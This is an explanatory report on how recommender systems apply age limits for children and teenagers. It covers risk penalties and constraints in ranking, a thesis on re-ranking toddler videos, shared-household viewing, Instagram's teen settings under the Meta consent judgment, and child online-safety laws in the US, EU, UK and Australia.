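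But with a penalty, a risky video can still rank first if its predicted engagement is high enough. Suppose the company raises λ to 3, which puts C at the top of the three. A new video, D, then arrives with predicted engagement of 0.95 and a 12% risk. It scores 0.59 against C's 0.47 and ranks first, even though it is 12 times as risky.

Errors in *r* also matter most for the most engaging videos. If a classifier estimates A's risk at 10% when it is actually 30%, A scores 0.70 at λ = 2 and returns to the top. The same error for a dull video would often not affect what people see, because the video would still rank too low.

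An unsuitable video can also get through when the system has assessed it correctly. Suppose a product team adds more predicted reactions to the engagement score, and every *e* doubles. The child-safety setting then loses half its force, although nobody has changed it. A λ of 2 now has the effect that a λ of 1 had before, and A ranks higher again.

### Setting a maximum

A constraint sets a limit on risk, *r*, and the system looks for the highest engagement, *e*, among the items within that limit. With a limit of 0.02, only C qualifies, and D is excluded however engaging it is.

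Commercial recommenders already use constraints for other purposes. *Fast and Feasible* (Shirokovskikh, Soboleva and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for the online marketplace Avito to earn more from paid promotions without making search results less relevant or raising the risk of fraud. The method maximizes revenue for each search while keeping other measures, such as relevance, within limits. An exact solution would take too long for a live service, so the algorithm repeatedly swaps neighboring items, either to raise revenue or to bring a measure back within its limit. A video service could maximize engagement instead of revenue and include a limit on unsuitability.

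The effect of a limit depends on whether it applies to each item or to the list as a whole. If nine videos each have a 1% risk and a tenth has an 11% risk, the average is 2%, so the list would pass a 2% limit even with the 11% video in it. *LUCid* uses the stricter, item-by-item approach for films for teenagers. Its instructions require every title to be assessed separately, and one clearly inappropriate film fails the entire answer.

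A limit on each item's risk can still let risk build up across many items. Suppose a teenager watches 90 videos in a day, each with a risk of exactly 2%. On average, 1.8 of them will be unsuitable, and if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 84%. To bring the average down to one unsuitable video a month, the company would need a limit of about 0.04% per video, which most classifiers are far too imprecise to enforce.

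A strict limit may also leave nothing to show. The company has to decide in advance whether to show a short page or relax the limit. If it relaxes the limit whenever suitable videos run out, 6-year-olds who watch the most will get the least protection.

### Why data cannot choose the number

Research can improve the inputs to these formulas. A company can check whether about 5 in every 100 videos with an estimated risk of 5% turn out to be unsuitable. It can also measure how much viewing falls at each value of λ. Neither measurement determines how many enjoyable videos it takes to outweigh one frightening one.

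The right λ depends on how bad the frightening video is, who watches it and what the child misses instead. The parent of a 6-year-old with nightmares might reasonably want λ to be 50. At that setting, a 14-year-old with a question about puberty could lose useful videos, since a cautious classifier may give anything about bodies a high *r*. Choosing a limit requires the same judgment, though on a different scale. Among A, B and C, a limit of 0.02 picks the same video as any λ above 2.5.

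Leaving out the penalty is also a decision, because it sets λ to zero and gives unsuitability no weight. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that satisfying users' preferences is a weak justification for recommender systems in general. It would be an especially weak reason for a company to ignore a child's age limit, because the limit is meant to withhold some things the child would happily watch.

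The definition of *r* also involves judgment, because a classifier learns from people's labels, and two careful people may disagree about how to label a cartoon fistfight. The resulting number partly reflects the labelers' opinions, even though it looks like a measurement.

### Re-ranking videos for toddlers

de Water's *Keep It PG or Let It Go?* (2025), a master's thesis at Delft, tested how well re-ranking works with realistic estimates. It used 4,797 YouTube videos that Papadamou and colleagues had labeled for children aged 1 to 5. The labels separate suitable videos from irrelevant ones, such as a lesson on complex numbers, which are harmless but of no interest to a toddler. They also separate restricted videos, which are for older viewers, from disturbing ones, which disguise harmful material as children's entertainment.

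de Water trained a classifier on metadata, such as a video's title, category and view count, without analyzing the footage itself. Each predicted label had a value: 2 for suitable, 1 for irrelevant, −1 for restricted and −2 for disturbing. Multiplying that value by the classifier's confidence gave the video's new score. A video with no data scored zero.

The classifier was weak. It correctly labeled 64% of videos in cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on portions of its training data, but only 49% of a separate set of 459. It identified none of the restricted videos in that set.

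de Water then reordered 355 lists of related videos that YouTube had produced. Other versions used only a video's category or view count, and two versions combined all three signals. The table compares YouTube's order with the classifier's and with one of the combinations. The last row is what remains after subtracting the other two from 100%.

| Video in first place | YouTube's order | Classifier | Combined signals |
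|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable or irrelevant | 17% | 69% | 72% |
| Restricted or disturbing | 9% | 27% | 28% |
| No label | 74% | 4% | 0% |

After re-ranking, videos made for toddlers took first place in as many as 62% of lists, up from 14%. But restricted or disturbing videos also took first place about three times as often as before, and the disturbing ones alone rose from 1% of lists to between 8% and 11%. This is a serious failure because toddlers tend to choose one of the first videos they see, and autoplay may start the top one for them.

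The failure may have been somewhat less severe than the test suggests. Most lists contained only two or three labeled videos, and re-ranking moved these above the unlabeled ones that had usually come first. Nobody knows how many of the unlabeled videos were unsuitable. Among lists with a labeled video in first place, the unsuitable share fell from about 35% to between 28% and 31%. That is a small improvement at best, and the experiment can't establish whether toddlers would see fewer unsuitable videos overall.

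Disturbing videos are hard to catch from metadata because their makers choose titles and characters that appeal to children. *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (2025), an audit of TikTok's version for under-13s, addresses this by assessing separately whether a video would appeal to children and whether it contains anything inappropriate for them. A violent cartoon meets both criteria, but its metadata is much better evidence of the appeal than of the violence.

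The scoring rule amplified the classifier's confident mistakes. If the classifier labeled a disturbing video suitable with 70% confidence, the video scored 1.4 and ranked above every unlabeled video. With a classifier this weak, it would be safer to use its predictions only to move videos down, and to move a video up only after a person has checked it.

### Feeds without personalization

A non-personalized feed doesn't use predicted engagement, so the 14-year-old can linger on a post about dieting without getting more like it. This may help a teenager whose feed has narrowed to one unhappy subject more than any filter on individual posts would.

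A time-ordered feed is a poor age limit, however. It shows the newest posts from followed accounts, suitable or not, unless the platform also applies a filter. It also gives more space to accounts that post a lot. If one account posts 20 times a day and four friends post once each, the busy account fills 83% of the feed. This type of feed also does little for a 6-year-old, who doesn't follow anybody.

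A list of the most popular titles also ignores personal history, but it can still be unsuitable for a young child. In *When Preference Is Not Enough*, the popularity list was one of the eight algorithms that gave children a large share of high-maturity films, because overall popularity mostly reflects what is popular with adults.

Signing out of an account may not stop personalization. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a study of YouTube recommendations in Kyrgyzstan, notes that browser cookies can track viewing even when nobody has logged in. The researchers used viewing history to create four artificial users: a child and an adult interested in Kyrgyz-language videos, and a child and an adult interested in Russian ones. Automated browsers played a set of videos for each user, then recorded what YouTube recommended. A family that shares a browser can create the same kind of history by accident,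 though theirs mixes several people's viewing.

### One television, several viewers

Profiles are the standard remedy for blended histories. Each household member has a separate record and limits, so the ranking can apply a stricter rule to a 6-year-old than to a 14-year-old. This works if everyone chooses the right profile every time.

Suppose everything the example household watches goes into the parent's profile. In one week the 6-year-old watches 70 six-minute cartoons, and the parent watches two thrillers of two hours each. Cartoons then make up 97% of the plays and 64% of the viewing time. On either measure, the parent will see a lot of cartoons on the opening screen. The thrillers also stay in the history, so the child may see more thrillers the next morning.

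Recommendations can also reveal what someone watched in private. If a 14-year-old watches several videos about coming out or an eating disorder on the family television, similar ones may appear when a parent next turns it on. The parent could then learn part of the child's viewing history without looking at it.

Separate profiles keep a parent's viewing out of a child's recommendations, but the child's profile still needs an age limit because those recommendations also draw on the viewing of thousands of strangers with similar taste. The 174 MyAnimeList users with no high-maturity titles in their histories had their own records and were still recommended such titles.

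Some systems could try to guess who is watching. Time of day is one clue, and the first choice of program is another. Suppose the parent starts half of all sessions on the television, the 14-year-old 30% and the 6-year-old 20%. Suppose also that the chance of starting with a cartoon is 5% for the parent, 10% for the teenager and 90% for the child. When a session starts with a cartoon, the probability that the 6-year-old chose it is

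(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.50 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 77%

The guess would be wrong about a quarter of the time. For an age limit, the system would need to act on much weaker evidence, perhaps by applying the child's limit whenever the probability that the child is present is above 5%. That would protect the child more often but also interrupt adults more often.

*ECP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for promoting entertainment, tests whether AI models can infer a viewer's age class from anonymous viewing records, under instructions not to try to identify the person. A household might still object to a television that estimates when a child is watching alone. Even a correct estimate would cover only the person who chose the program, so it would miss a 6-year-old on the sofa when a parent starts a thriller.

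### Choosing one film for three people

When a household watches together, a recommendation has to suit the group rather than a single profile. Researchers on group recommendation usually either merge everyone's history and treat the group as a single viewer, as a shared account does by accident, or predict a rating for each person and then combine the ratings.

Suppose the predicted ratings from the parent, the teenager and the child are 9, 8 and 2 for film X, and 6 each for film Y. Film X is also above the child's age limit.

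| Rule | Film X | Film Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average rating | 6.3 | 6 | X |
| Most people prefer it | 2 people | 1 person | X |
| Highest rating from the least satisfied person | 2 | 6 | Y |
| Highest product of the ratings | 144 | 216 | Y |
| Age veto before any count | Removed | 6 on average | Y |

Averaging the ratings counts everyone's enjoyment equally, so the parent and teenager can outweigh a miserable 6-year-old. A rule called "least misery" protects the least satisfied person. PolyLens, a group version of the MovieLens website from around 2001, used this rule on the theory that a small group is only as happy as its unhappiest member. Multiplying the ratings is a compromise between the two methods, because everyone's rating counts but one very low rating greatly reduces the result.

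Least misery can let one person decide for the whole family. If the child rates everything except one cartoon series at 1, the family will watch that series every night. It also rewards exaggeration. If the teenager claims to rate Y at 1, the lowest rating is 1 for Y and 2 for X, so X wins. Averaging rewards exaggeration too, since the child can make Y win by rating X at 1 and Y at 10.

A household could instead keep the average and give the child's rating extra weight. Film Y wins once the child's rating counts more than 1.25 times as much as each of the others. Like λ, that weight sets how much one person's bad evening matters compared with other people's good ones, and viewing records can't show what it should be. Taking turns may be fairer than any formula for a single night, since the child can have Y today and the teenager can choose tomorrow.

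Every rule in the table except the veto combines what people want, so none of those rules is an age limit. Suppose Z is a horror film that the parent would rate 8 and the teenager and child would each rate 9. Z beats both X and Y under all of those rules. The veto removes Z because of its label, before counting anyone's rating. A family can use the same mechanism for a rule of its own, such as no films in which a dog dies.

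A veto based on the youngest child's age limit also removes films that older children are allowed to watch. In the MovieLens catalog, about 14% of films have a general-audience label, while 47% are PG-13 or milder. If the television always applied a general-audience limit for the 6-year-old's sake, the 14-year-old would lose about 70% of the films a PG-13 limit allows.

That makes it important to end the veto when the child leaves the room. Once the 6-year-old is in bed, film X averages 8.5 against 6 for Y, and it wins under every rule in the table if the teenager's age limit allows it. But the television can't reliably detect when the child has gone to bed, so somebody has to change the profile manually.

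## When a teenager, a parent and a platform disagree, whose setting applies?

Suppose the 14-year-old in the example household likes Instagram's recommended videos, but the parent would prefer a feed of posts from friends. Whose choice applies depends on the setting. In general, Meta decides which options exist, a parent with a linked account chooses among them, and the teenager keeps a few choices that the parent can't remove. For example, the parent can enforce a daily time limit but can't block the recommended feed.

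Much of this order of precedence now comes from the Meta consent judgment. A federal judge in Oakland, California, signed it on August 26, 2026, and it took effect the next day, according to PPC Land (2026). Most of its terms last ten years. Florida and New Mexico did not join. Meta (2026) lists Texas as a participant, but EFF says it stayed out. California did join, so this example assumes the household lives there.

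### Meta writes the definition of suitable

The judgment appeals generally to the views of US parents, experts and teenagers, but for legal purposes it defines unsuitable content more narrowly. In the text that EFF quotes, unsuitable content means whatever Meta's own Community Standards prohibit under certain headings, including nudity, graphic violence, gambling and self-harm, plus whatever falls under Meta's special policies for teenagers on matters such as risky stunts. The judgment likewise defines a suitable experience as whatever Meta's "13+" content setting allows.

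If a parent thinks a video is wrong for a 14-year-old but Meta's rules permit it, Meta can show it without breaching the judgment. Surveys of parents could influence Meta's rules, but one parent's objection has no legal force.

The definition of an unsuitable account is narrower still. It covers accounts that regularly post unsuitable material about nudity and sexual activity, restricted goods, or suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and accounts whose name, photo or biography suggests such material. Graphic violence is listed only for individual posts, so Meta must keep a violent video from the 14-year-old, but the judgment doesn't oblige it to treat an account that often posts such videos as unsuitable.

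In *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* (Ortutay, 2026), Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, objects that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm". He is largely right, but Meta has promised to maintain its current content standards, and the states can go to court if they think it has broken the agreement. EFF, by contrast, worries that a state attorney general could use this power to push posts about sexuality or reproductive health out of teenagers' feeds.

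Meta also devised the 13+ setting itself. A later update to its *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025) confirms that the film industry's ratings body was not involved.

A household can choose among content settings that Meta defines. A parent who finds 13+ too permissive can pick a stricter setting called "Limited Content". The teenager can't choose anything looser than 13+ without a parent's permission, and Meta accepts that permission only from a parent who has supervision switched on.

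In the past two years, older teenagers have lost some control over their settings. When Teen Accounts began, only users under 16 needed permission to loosen their settings, according to Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024). A 16-year-old could loosen them without permission unless a parent had turned on supervision. The 13+ rule applies to every Teen Account, and the judgment's time limits apply to everyone under 18, so the age at which users can decide these settings for themselves has risen from 16 to 18.

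### Who chooses the feed

The judgment gave Meta four months, until December 27, 2026, to offer teenagers a non-personalized feed. The option has to be clearly labeled, visible without scrolling and no more than three gestures away. Meta must also let teenagers turn off autoplay.

When a parent starts supervising the account, the parent gains control over both choices, according to EFF. Meta says parents can adjust the teenager's default experience to "require" either setting. This could mean that the parent only changes the default, which the teenager could still switch out of, or that the parent sets a requirement the teenager can't change.

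*Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a change Instagram announced for December. Teenagers can have a non-personalized "Following" version of the Home feed, the Reels feed or both. A supervising parent can make "Following" the default, but the teenager can still open the recommended feed, called "For you".

According to Instagram's help pages, quoted in *Instagram Following Feed for Teens* (Rivera, 2026), supervised teenagers "can always access For you". A parent can make the Following feed appear when the app opens, but the teenager can leave it with a tap or two. The Following feed returns the next time the app opens.

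In practice, the parent can add friction. If the 14-year-old opens Instagram 12 times a day, getting to the recommended videos each time now takes 12 deliberate choices instead of none. That won't stop a teenager who wants those videos, but it could make a difference to one who opens the app to check on a friend and would otherwise end up watching Reels for an hour. How often teenagers switch back is unknown because the rollout has only just begun.

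It is less clear whether the 14-year-old can make the Following feed the default without a parent. In August, Meta said teenagers would be able to choose a non-algorithmic feed "as their default". Engadget later corrected its article on the rollout, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* (Bell, 2026). The corrected text, which Ammon News reprinted as *US teens, and only teens, can have a ‘Following’ feed*, says that only a parent or guardian can change the default feed.

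If the correction is accurate, Meta has delivered less than it announced. A teenager who wants a calmer feed would have to select it on every visit or accept a parent's supervision to keep it on. Requiring a parent for this would be odd, because parents are usually involved to stop teenagers from removing protections, and this teenager wants to keep one.

A supervised teenager may also be able to turn autoplay back on, because Meta used the same word, "require", for the parent's power over it. The new autoplay control is probably one of the further protections that Meta plans for 2027, since Rivera found only two changes on Instagram's December list, the feed and a set of screen-time reminders.

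Under the judgment, only a parent can lift the two-hour daily limit or the block between midnight and 6 a.m. The 14-year-old can still choose between recommended and chronological posts during those two hours.

### Can a parent tighten a setting alone?

According to EFF's analysis, supervising parents can loosen a teenager's settings on their own but need the teenager's permission to tighten them. If that were a general rule, the parent could extend the time limit without the 14-year-old's agreement but would need it to switch the opening feed to friends' posts.

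The rule doesn't fit the other evidence. Replacing a recommended feed with a chronological one and turning off autoplay are both restrictions. Meta's announcement says parents can do both and doesn't mention the teenager's permission. Instagram's help pages describe the default feed as something the parent turns on. Parents can also choose the stricter content setting. EFF quotes no clause to support its statement, and the judgment's definitions and product rules, in Sections I and II, do not appear to contain one. EFF's own post also says control over recommendations and autoplay passes to the parent.

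Rivera, citing the company's guide, notes that supervision on Instagram starts only if both the teenager and the parent agree. The teenager can later end it, and Instagram then notifies the parent. So the 14-year-old can refuse or end supervision as a whole but can't veto individual settings while it is in place. EFF may have had this in mind.

That veto gives the teenager something to bargain with. Let *b* be what the 14-year-old gains from settings the parent loosens, *c* what they lose from settings the parent tightens, and *m* the cost of being watched. A teenager who considers nothing else will keep supervision only if

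*b* > *c* + *m*

A parent who sets the Following feed but allows a third hour at weekends might meet that condition. If a parent only restricts, *b* is zero and the teenager does better by leaving.

Ending supervision also has a drawback for the teenager, because the account goes back to Meta's rules for unsupervised teenagers. The two-hour limit applies again, and nobody in the household can lift it. Parents also have powers outside the app, such as taking the phone away, and a 14-year-old who ends supervision will probably have to explain why, since the parent is notified.

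If nobody sets up supervision, the parent has no say inside the app and can neither tighten nor loosen the content setting. Meta's defaults bind the teenager, who decides everything Meta leaves open.

### What a supervising parent learns

Supervision gives the parent information as well as control. Under the judgment, Meta must tell the parent how much time the teenager spends on its services, with separate figures for messaging and long videos. It must also supply the usernames of the teenager's connections, people who message the teenager and anyone the teenager reports. According to EFF, parents also learn about suspected second accounts and receive a notice if the teenager repeatedly searches for material related to suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

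Meta says it will also tell parents about contact with potentially suspicious adults and attempts to change protective settings. Parents can see whom their teenager has chatted with on Instagram in the past seven days, but they can't read the messages.

None of these items records what the recommender showed. Since 2024, Instagram has let supervising parents see topics that a teenager has chosen, but these are a poor guide to what the ranking adds on its own. The parent could know the names of everyone who messaged the 14-year-old this week and still not know that a third of the feed was about dieting. Knowing about the dieting content would be more useful to a parent deciding between the recommended and the chronological feed.

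The package also combines features that a family might want separately. Suppose the 14-year-old and the parent agree that two hours is too short on a Saturday. To change the limit, they must turn on supervision, which also shows the parent the teenager's list of contacts. EFF regards this as a serious loss of privacy and autonomy for teenagers, and it will most affect those who have good reason to keep something from a parent.

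### Should personalized ranking be the default?

The sharpest criticism of the agreement concerns its default setting. In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, considers the non-algorithmic feed the settlement's most significant measure against compulsive use, but objects that teenagers have to opt in to it. Meta can still collect behavioral data and use it to keep them scrolling. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's online safety, makes a similar complaint in Ortutay's report and thinks the deal relies too much on tools for parents.

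Suppose only one teenager in ten would change the default opening feed, whichever it was. If personalized ranking were the default, 10 in 100 would start on the chronological feed, compared with 90 in 100 if the chronological feed were the default. The gap in actual use would be smaller, because some of those 90 would tap "For you" after opening the app, but it would probably still be large.

Ortutay reports that very few teenagers used Instagram's "take a break" prompt when they had to turn it on themselves. This came up when a lawyer for the states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. Meta later turned the prompt on by default for teenagers, but they could still swipe it away, so a default that reaches every teenager can have little effect on each of them.

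Meta's public case for the agreement is mostly about other companies. Meta argues that teenagers move between dozens of apps in a day, so a limit on one app sends them to another unless TikTok and YouTube adopt the same rules. Under the settlement, Meta will pay about $5.3 billion of the roughly $18 billion total only if those two companies introduce a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age assurance, and make matching payments.

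Children can switch from one app to another, which is a good reason to want common rules, but it doesn't explain why personalized ranking should be the default. None of the three measures required of TikTok and YouTube concerns ranking. If both companies joined, Meta's daily limit would fall to one hour per app and its night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., but its apps would still open to the recommended feed.

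Mosseri gave a more direct reason in 2024 remarks quoted in the Engadget article. He said Instagram had tested a default Following feed several times, and that people in the tests used the app less and less and reported being less satisfied on average. Some forgot they were in the Following feed. Their friends then received fewer likes and messages and began to use Instagram less too.

The fall in use is weak evidence for Meta's position, because use is a poor guide to what people want. The fall in satisfaction is better evidence, but Mosseri gave no figures in those remarks and described Instagram users in general. A 14-year-old whose feed has filled up with diet videos may react differently from the average adult. Meta could help settle this by publishing the December results for teenagers, including how satisfied they are and how many switch back.

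EPIC's model law would let a platform shape anyone's feed using preferences the user has expressed, so a teenager's feed wouldn't have to be chronological. It would allow ranking based on wider behavioral data only for adults who opt in. This seems a better default for the 14-year-old than either of Instagram's feeds. The platform could recommend posts about football or drawing without treating a pause over a distressing post as a request for more. This would also help a teenager who follows only a dozen accounts and would otherwise run out of new posts in minutes.

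### What teenagers control themselves

Teenagers keep some controls whatever their parents have chosen. In 2024 Meta began testing a reset that clears recommendations across Explore, Reels and the main feed. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) states that teenagers can use it. Bell (2026) reported in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that Instagram extended its tools for personalizing the algorithm to the main feed in June 2026, although, according to the headline, users could not ask for more posts from accounts they follow.

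These tools give the 14-year-old more influence than the parent over what the recommended feed shows. The parent can add a step to reach that feed but can't adjust it to show less about dieting, as the teenager can try to do. After a reset, the system starts learning again from the next tap, and it may return to the same subjects if the teenager pauses on the same kinds of posts.

### How other services divide control

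YouTube gives parents more control than Instagram over at least one feed. On a supervised account, a parent can block the Shorts feed by setting its time limit to zero, whereas Instagram's parent-set default leaves Reels recommendations easy to reach. Autoplay has also been off by default on YouTube for users aged 13 to 17 since 2021, while on Instagram the teenager or parent has to turn it off.

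On YouTube, a parent's control depends on the child's age. A parent's settings are binding for a 6-year-old. For teenagers, YouTube introduced supervision in 2024 as a voluntary link between accounts that shows the parent the teenager's uploads, subscriptions and comments.

TikTok's supervision tool, Family Pairing, lets a parent filter keywords out of the teenager's feed. The teenager can see which words the parent has chosen, which makes the restriction easier to argue about. Teenagers can also filter keywords themselves and refresh the whole feed. Since 2023, TikTok has applied a default 60-minute daily limit to users under 18, but a 14-year-old can pass it by entering a passcode unless a paired parent controls the limit. This makes it a much weaker default than Meta's two-hour limit, even though it allows half as much time.

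Pinterest leaves most decisions about recommendations to the user. Its home feed tuner lets people remove interests and past activity that shape what they see, while a parent can set a passcode that locks certain account settings. X offered no linked parent account as of 2025, so the disagreement there is between the teenager and the company alone. Any user can switch from X's "For you" feed to "Following", but in November 2025 X began ranking that feed by default too, and users who want posts in time order have to select that separately. A parent who checks only the tab's name could miss that a feed of followed accounts may still be personalized.

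Researchers at the London School of Economics reported in 2026 that large platforms had moved away from protective defaults and toward tools for parents. The Meta judgment only partly fits that trend. Its time limits protect teenagers even if their parents do nothing, but its strictest content setting and lasting change of feed require a parent to have turned on supervision. This difference matters most for teenagers whose parents are busy, absent or unfamiliar with the app, because those parents are less likely to turn it on.

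The table shows who holds each power on Instagram in a participating state as of December 2026. The autoplay row describes what Meta has announced, and the last row gives a YouTube setting for comparison.

| Choice | Who sets the default | Who can change it | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as suitable | Meta, through its 13+ setting and its own standards | Meta | A court, if Meta breaks the judgment |
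| Strictness of the content setting | Meta, at 13+ | A supervising parent, in either direction | The parent overrules the teenager |
| Feed that opens first | Meta, with recommendations | A supervising parent | The teenager, one visit at a time |
| Autoplay | Meta, with autoplay on | The teenager, or the parent under supervision | The parent, unless Meta lets the teenager switch back |
| Daily limit and night block | Meta, as the judgment requires | A supervising parent | The parent overrules the teenager |
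| Reset of recommendations | Meta, which keeps the existing history | The teenager | Meta has announced no parental override |
| Supervision | Meta, with supervision off | Parent and teenager together | The teenager can end it, and Instagram tells the parent |
| Shorts on a supervised YouTube account | YouTube, with the feed available | The parent, down to zero minutes | The parent overrules the child |

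## What may governments require, and what must they leave to parents?

Meta agreed to the settlement that governs the 14-year-old's Instagram account, but Google and TikTok weren't parties to it (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). To bind companies that haven't settled, a government has to pass a law. Legislatures have tried four designs, and each gives parents a different role.

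| Design | Who can change the default | Can a parent waive it? | What the recommender must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent for personalized feeds (California, New York) | A parent | Yes | Stop using a minor's data to choose posts until a parent agrees | California can enforce its feed rules during an appeal. New York's start on January 25, 2027, and face a lawsuit |
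| Duties on the platform (EU, UK) | Mostly the child, within limits the platform must keep | No | Keep harmful material out of children's feeds and respond to their feedback | In force |
| Minimum age for accounts (Australia) | Nobody | No | Nothing directly | In force since December 2025 |
| Consent at the app store (Texas) | A parent, one app at a time | Yes | Nothing | A judge blocked the law in December 2025, and the state appealed |

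### Laws that ask a parent first

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) restricts any "addictive feed", which it defines by the feed's use of data rather than by whether it causes compulsive use. *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026), a federal trial judge's ruling on the Act, gives the definition. A feed counts if it picks or orders several items that users made or shared, and uses information about the viewer or the viewer's device to do so. The definition would therefore cover a ranking designed to get teenagers off their phones if it used their viewing history, but not one that showed everybody the same gripping videos.

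The Act exempts posts from a creator the user has expressly asked for, requests to block or demote something, and searches that aren't tied to the user's history. It also exempts signals that the user is a minor, so a platform can still filter for age.

Under the Act, a company can't give a personalized feed to anyone it knows is under 18 without a parent's verifiable consent. If the parent consents, the feed is limited to one hour a day unless the parent changes the limit. From January 1, 2027, companies will have to apply these restrictions to everyone they haven't reasonably determined to be an adult, as Nelson (2025) explains in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, the appeals court's opinion on the Act.

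New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act works similarly. Unless a parent consents, users under 18 see posts only from accounts they follow or otherwise select, in a set order, such as chronological, according to LI Life Politics' *AG Proposes Rules Restricting Children’s Social Media Use*. Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026) reports that the final rules apply to services that get at least 20% of user activity from personalized feeds. Users who say they are adults will have to prove it, for example with an identity document or a video check, according to PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules* (2026).

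New York's September 2025 proposal also required the teenager's approval before a company could ask the parent, so a 14-year-old who wanted to see only friends' posts could keep that feed even if the parent preferred recommendations. California's statute requires only the parent's consent.

For the example household in California, SB 976 is stricter than the Meta consent judgment. The judgment lets Instagram open on recommended posts unless a parent intervenes, while SB 976 requires a parent's consent first. It is unclear how Instagram reconciles the two for Californian teenagers. Only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 976.

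The Act does much less for the 6-year-old. It covers YouTube but not a streaming service's own catalog, since users didn't make or share those films. If the television is signed in to the parent's account, YouTube can keep personalizing recommendations for an adult while a child watches.

### Duties that a parent can't waive

Under Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms accessible to minors must take appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure that minors have a high level of privacy, safety and security. Platforms may not show a user ads based on profiling if they know with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. They don't have to collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor.

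The word "appropriate" is too vague for an engineer to build from. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines add some detail, and although they aren't binding, the Commission uses them as a benchmark when it judges compliance. Under the guidelines, besides favoring chosen topics over viewing time, platforms should offer recommender settings that a child can understand. According to the summary by Better Internet for Kids, platforms should also explain why they recommended an item and how to change their recommendations, and should make sure a child's feedback alters the feed. This last measure would address the complaint of the UK teenagers who found the "not interested" button slow and inconsistent.

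The guidelines say parental tools should supplement these protections, not replace them. So a platform can't defend a poor default by saying a parent could have changed it. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Act through addictive design, including its highly personalized recommendations.

The UK has two sets of rules. The data protection regulator's Age Appropriate Design Code, which companies have had to follow since 2021, says services should switch profiling off by default for children unless they have a compelling reason not to, taking account of the child's best interests. It also says a child should get an obvious sign when a parent is monitoring them. Ofcom's codes under the Online Safety Act, in force since July 2025, require services that pose enough risk to keep likely pornography and material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders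 out of children's recommendations, and to give less prominence to some other harmful material. Large services must also let children say what they don't want to see.

A company may depart from Ofcom's codes if it can show that its own measures meet the same legal duty, but a parent who thinks a 14-year-old is mature enough for an unfiltered feed can't switch off Ofcom's protections, though the two can still watch something together. The advantage is that the protections also cover teenagers whose parents never open a settings page.

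The European approach is harder to check than California's. A court can establish whether a feed used a minor's viewing history without consent, but whether a platform did enough to reduce harm is a matter of degree, and the platform makes the first assessment. However, SB 976 applies the same feed rule to a 6-year-old and a 17-year-old, and it doesn't require the posts in a time-ordered feed to be suitable for either.

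Some US states have adopted duties of this kind. South Carolina's law, signed on February 5, 2026, requires "reasonable care" to prevent defined harms and makes companies assess how their recommendation systems affect younger users. It took effect immediately, and NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, sued four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Youth Panic Playbook* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice’s Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock* (2026) reports that an injunction blocked all of California's design code, passed in 2022, until March 2026, when an appeals court overturned large parts of the injunction.

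### Barring the account or the download

Australia's law requires certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. Companies face fines of up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalty. Parliament didn't include an exemption for parental consent, so a parent can't approve an account even for a careful 15-year-old.

The law sets no rules for how a recommender should treat children. Some children get around the age limit, and even a 14-year-old who obeys it can watch YouTube without signing in. YouTube can still suggest videos based on what someone has just watched on that device, but it can't apply settings tied to a teenager's account, such as keeping autoplay off. A minimum age prevents the company from keeping a lasting record of the child, but it also removes the main thing the company uses to tell that the viewer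 is a child.

App-store laws move the parent's decision even earlier, to before a child downloads an app. Utah passed the first in March 2025, and Texas soon followed. The Texas law requires app stores to determine each user's age band, link a minor's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent for every download or purchase. The store passes the age band to the app's developer.

Households need finer control than this law gives parents. A parent can allow or refuse Instagram, but the law gives them no power over what Instagram recommends once it is installed. The law also covers only phones and tablets, not the family television. The age band could still be useful under another law, because a platform that receives it can hardly claim not to know that a user is 14.

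In December 2025 a federal judge blocked the Texas law shortly before it was due to take effect. The judge compared it to making bookstores check every customer's age at the door and get a parent's permission before a minor could enter, and again for each book. The law was very broad for a measure meant to protect children from particular harms, because app stores carry dictionaries and Bible apps as well as social networks.

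### What the US Constitution allows

American states have less freedom than Australia or the EU to choose among these designs because the First Amendment restricts laws that burden speech. It protects children as well as adults, though not always to the same extent.

What a government may require depends largely on how closely a court examines the law. Strict scrutiny usually applies to laws that target speech because of its content. The state must then show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws pass this test. Intermediate scrutiny, which applies to many content-neutral laws, requires an important interest and a rule that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

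The oldest leading case favors the states. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a shop owner who sold two magazines with nude pictures to a 16-year-old. Adults had a right to buy the magazines, but a state could define obscenity more broadly for minors. The Court reasoned that the law supported parents, who could still buy the magazines for their children, and that the state had its own interest in children's welfare.

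Under *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a legislature can't restrict whatever it likes for minors just because parents can give permission. California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors, although parents could buy the games for them. The Court struck the law down because violence, unlike sexual material, had never been a category that states could keep from children. It said that such laws impose the government's authority, "subject only to a parental veto", rather than enforce parents' authority. If parental permission were enough to justify a restriction, the Court warned, a state could require a parent's written consent before a teenager attended a political rally.

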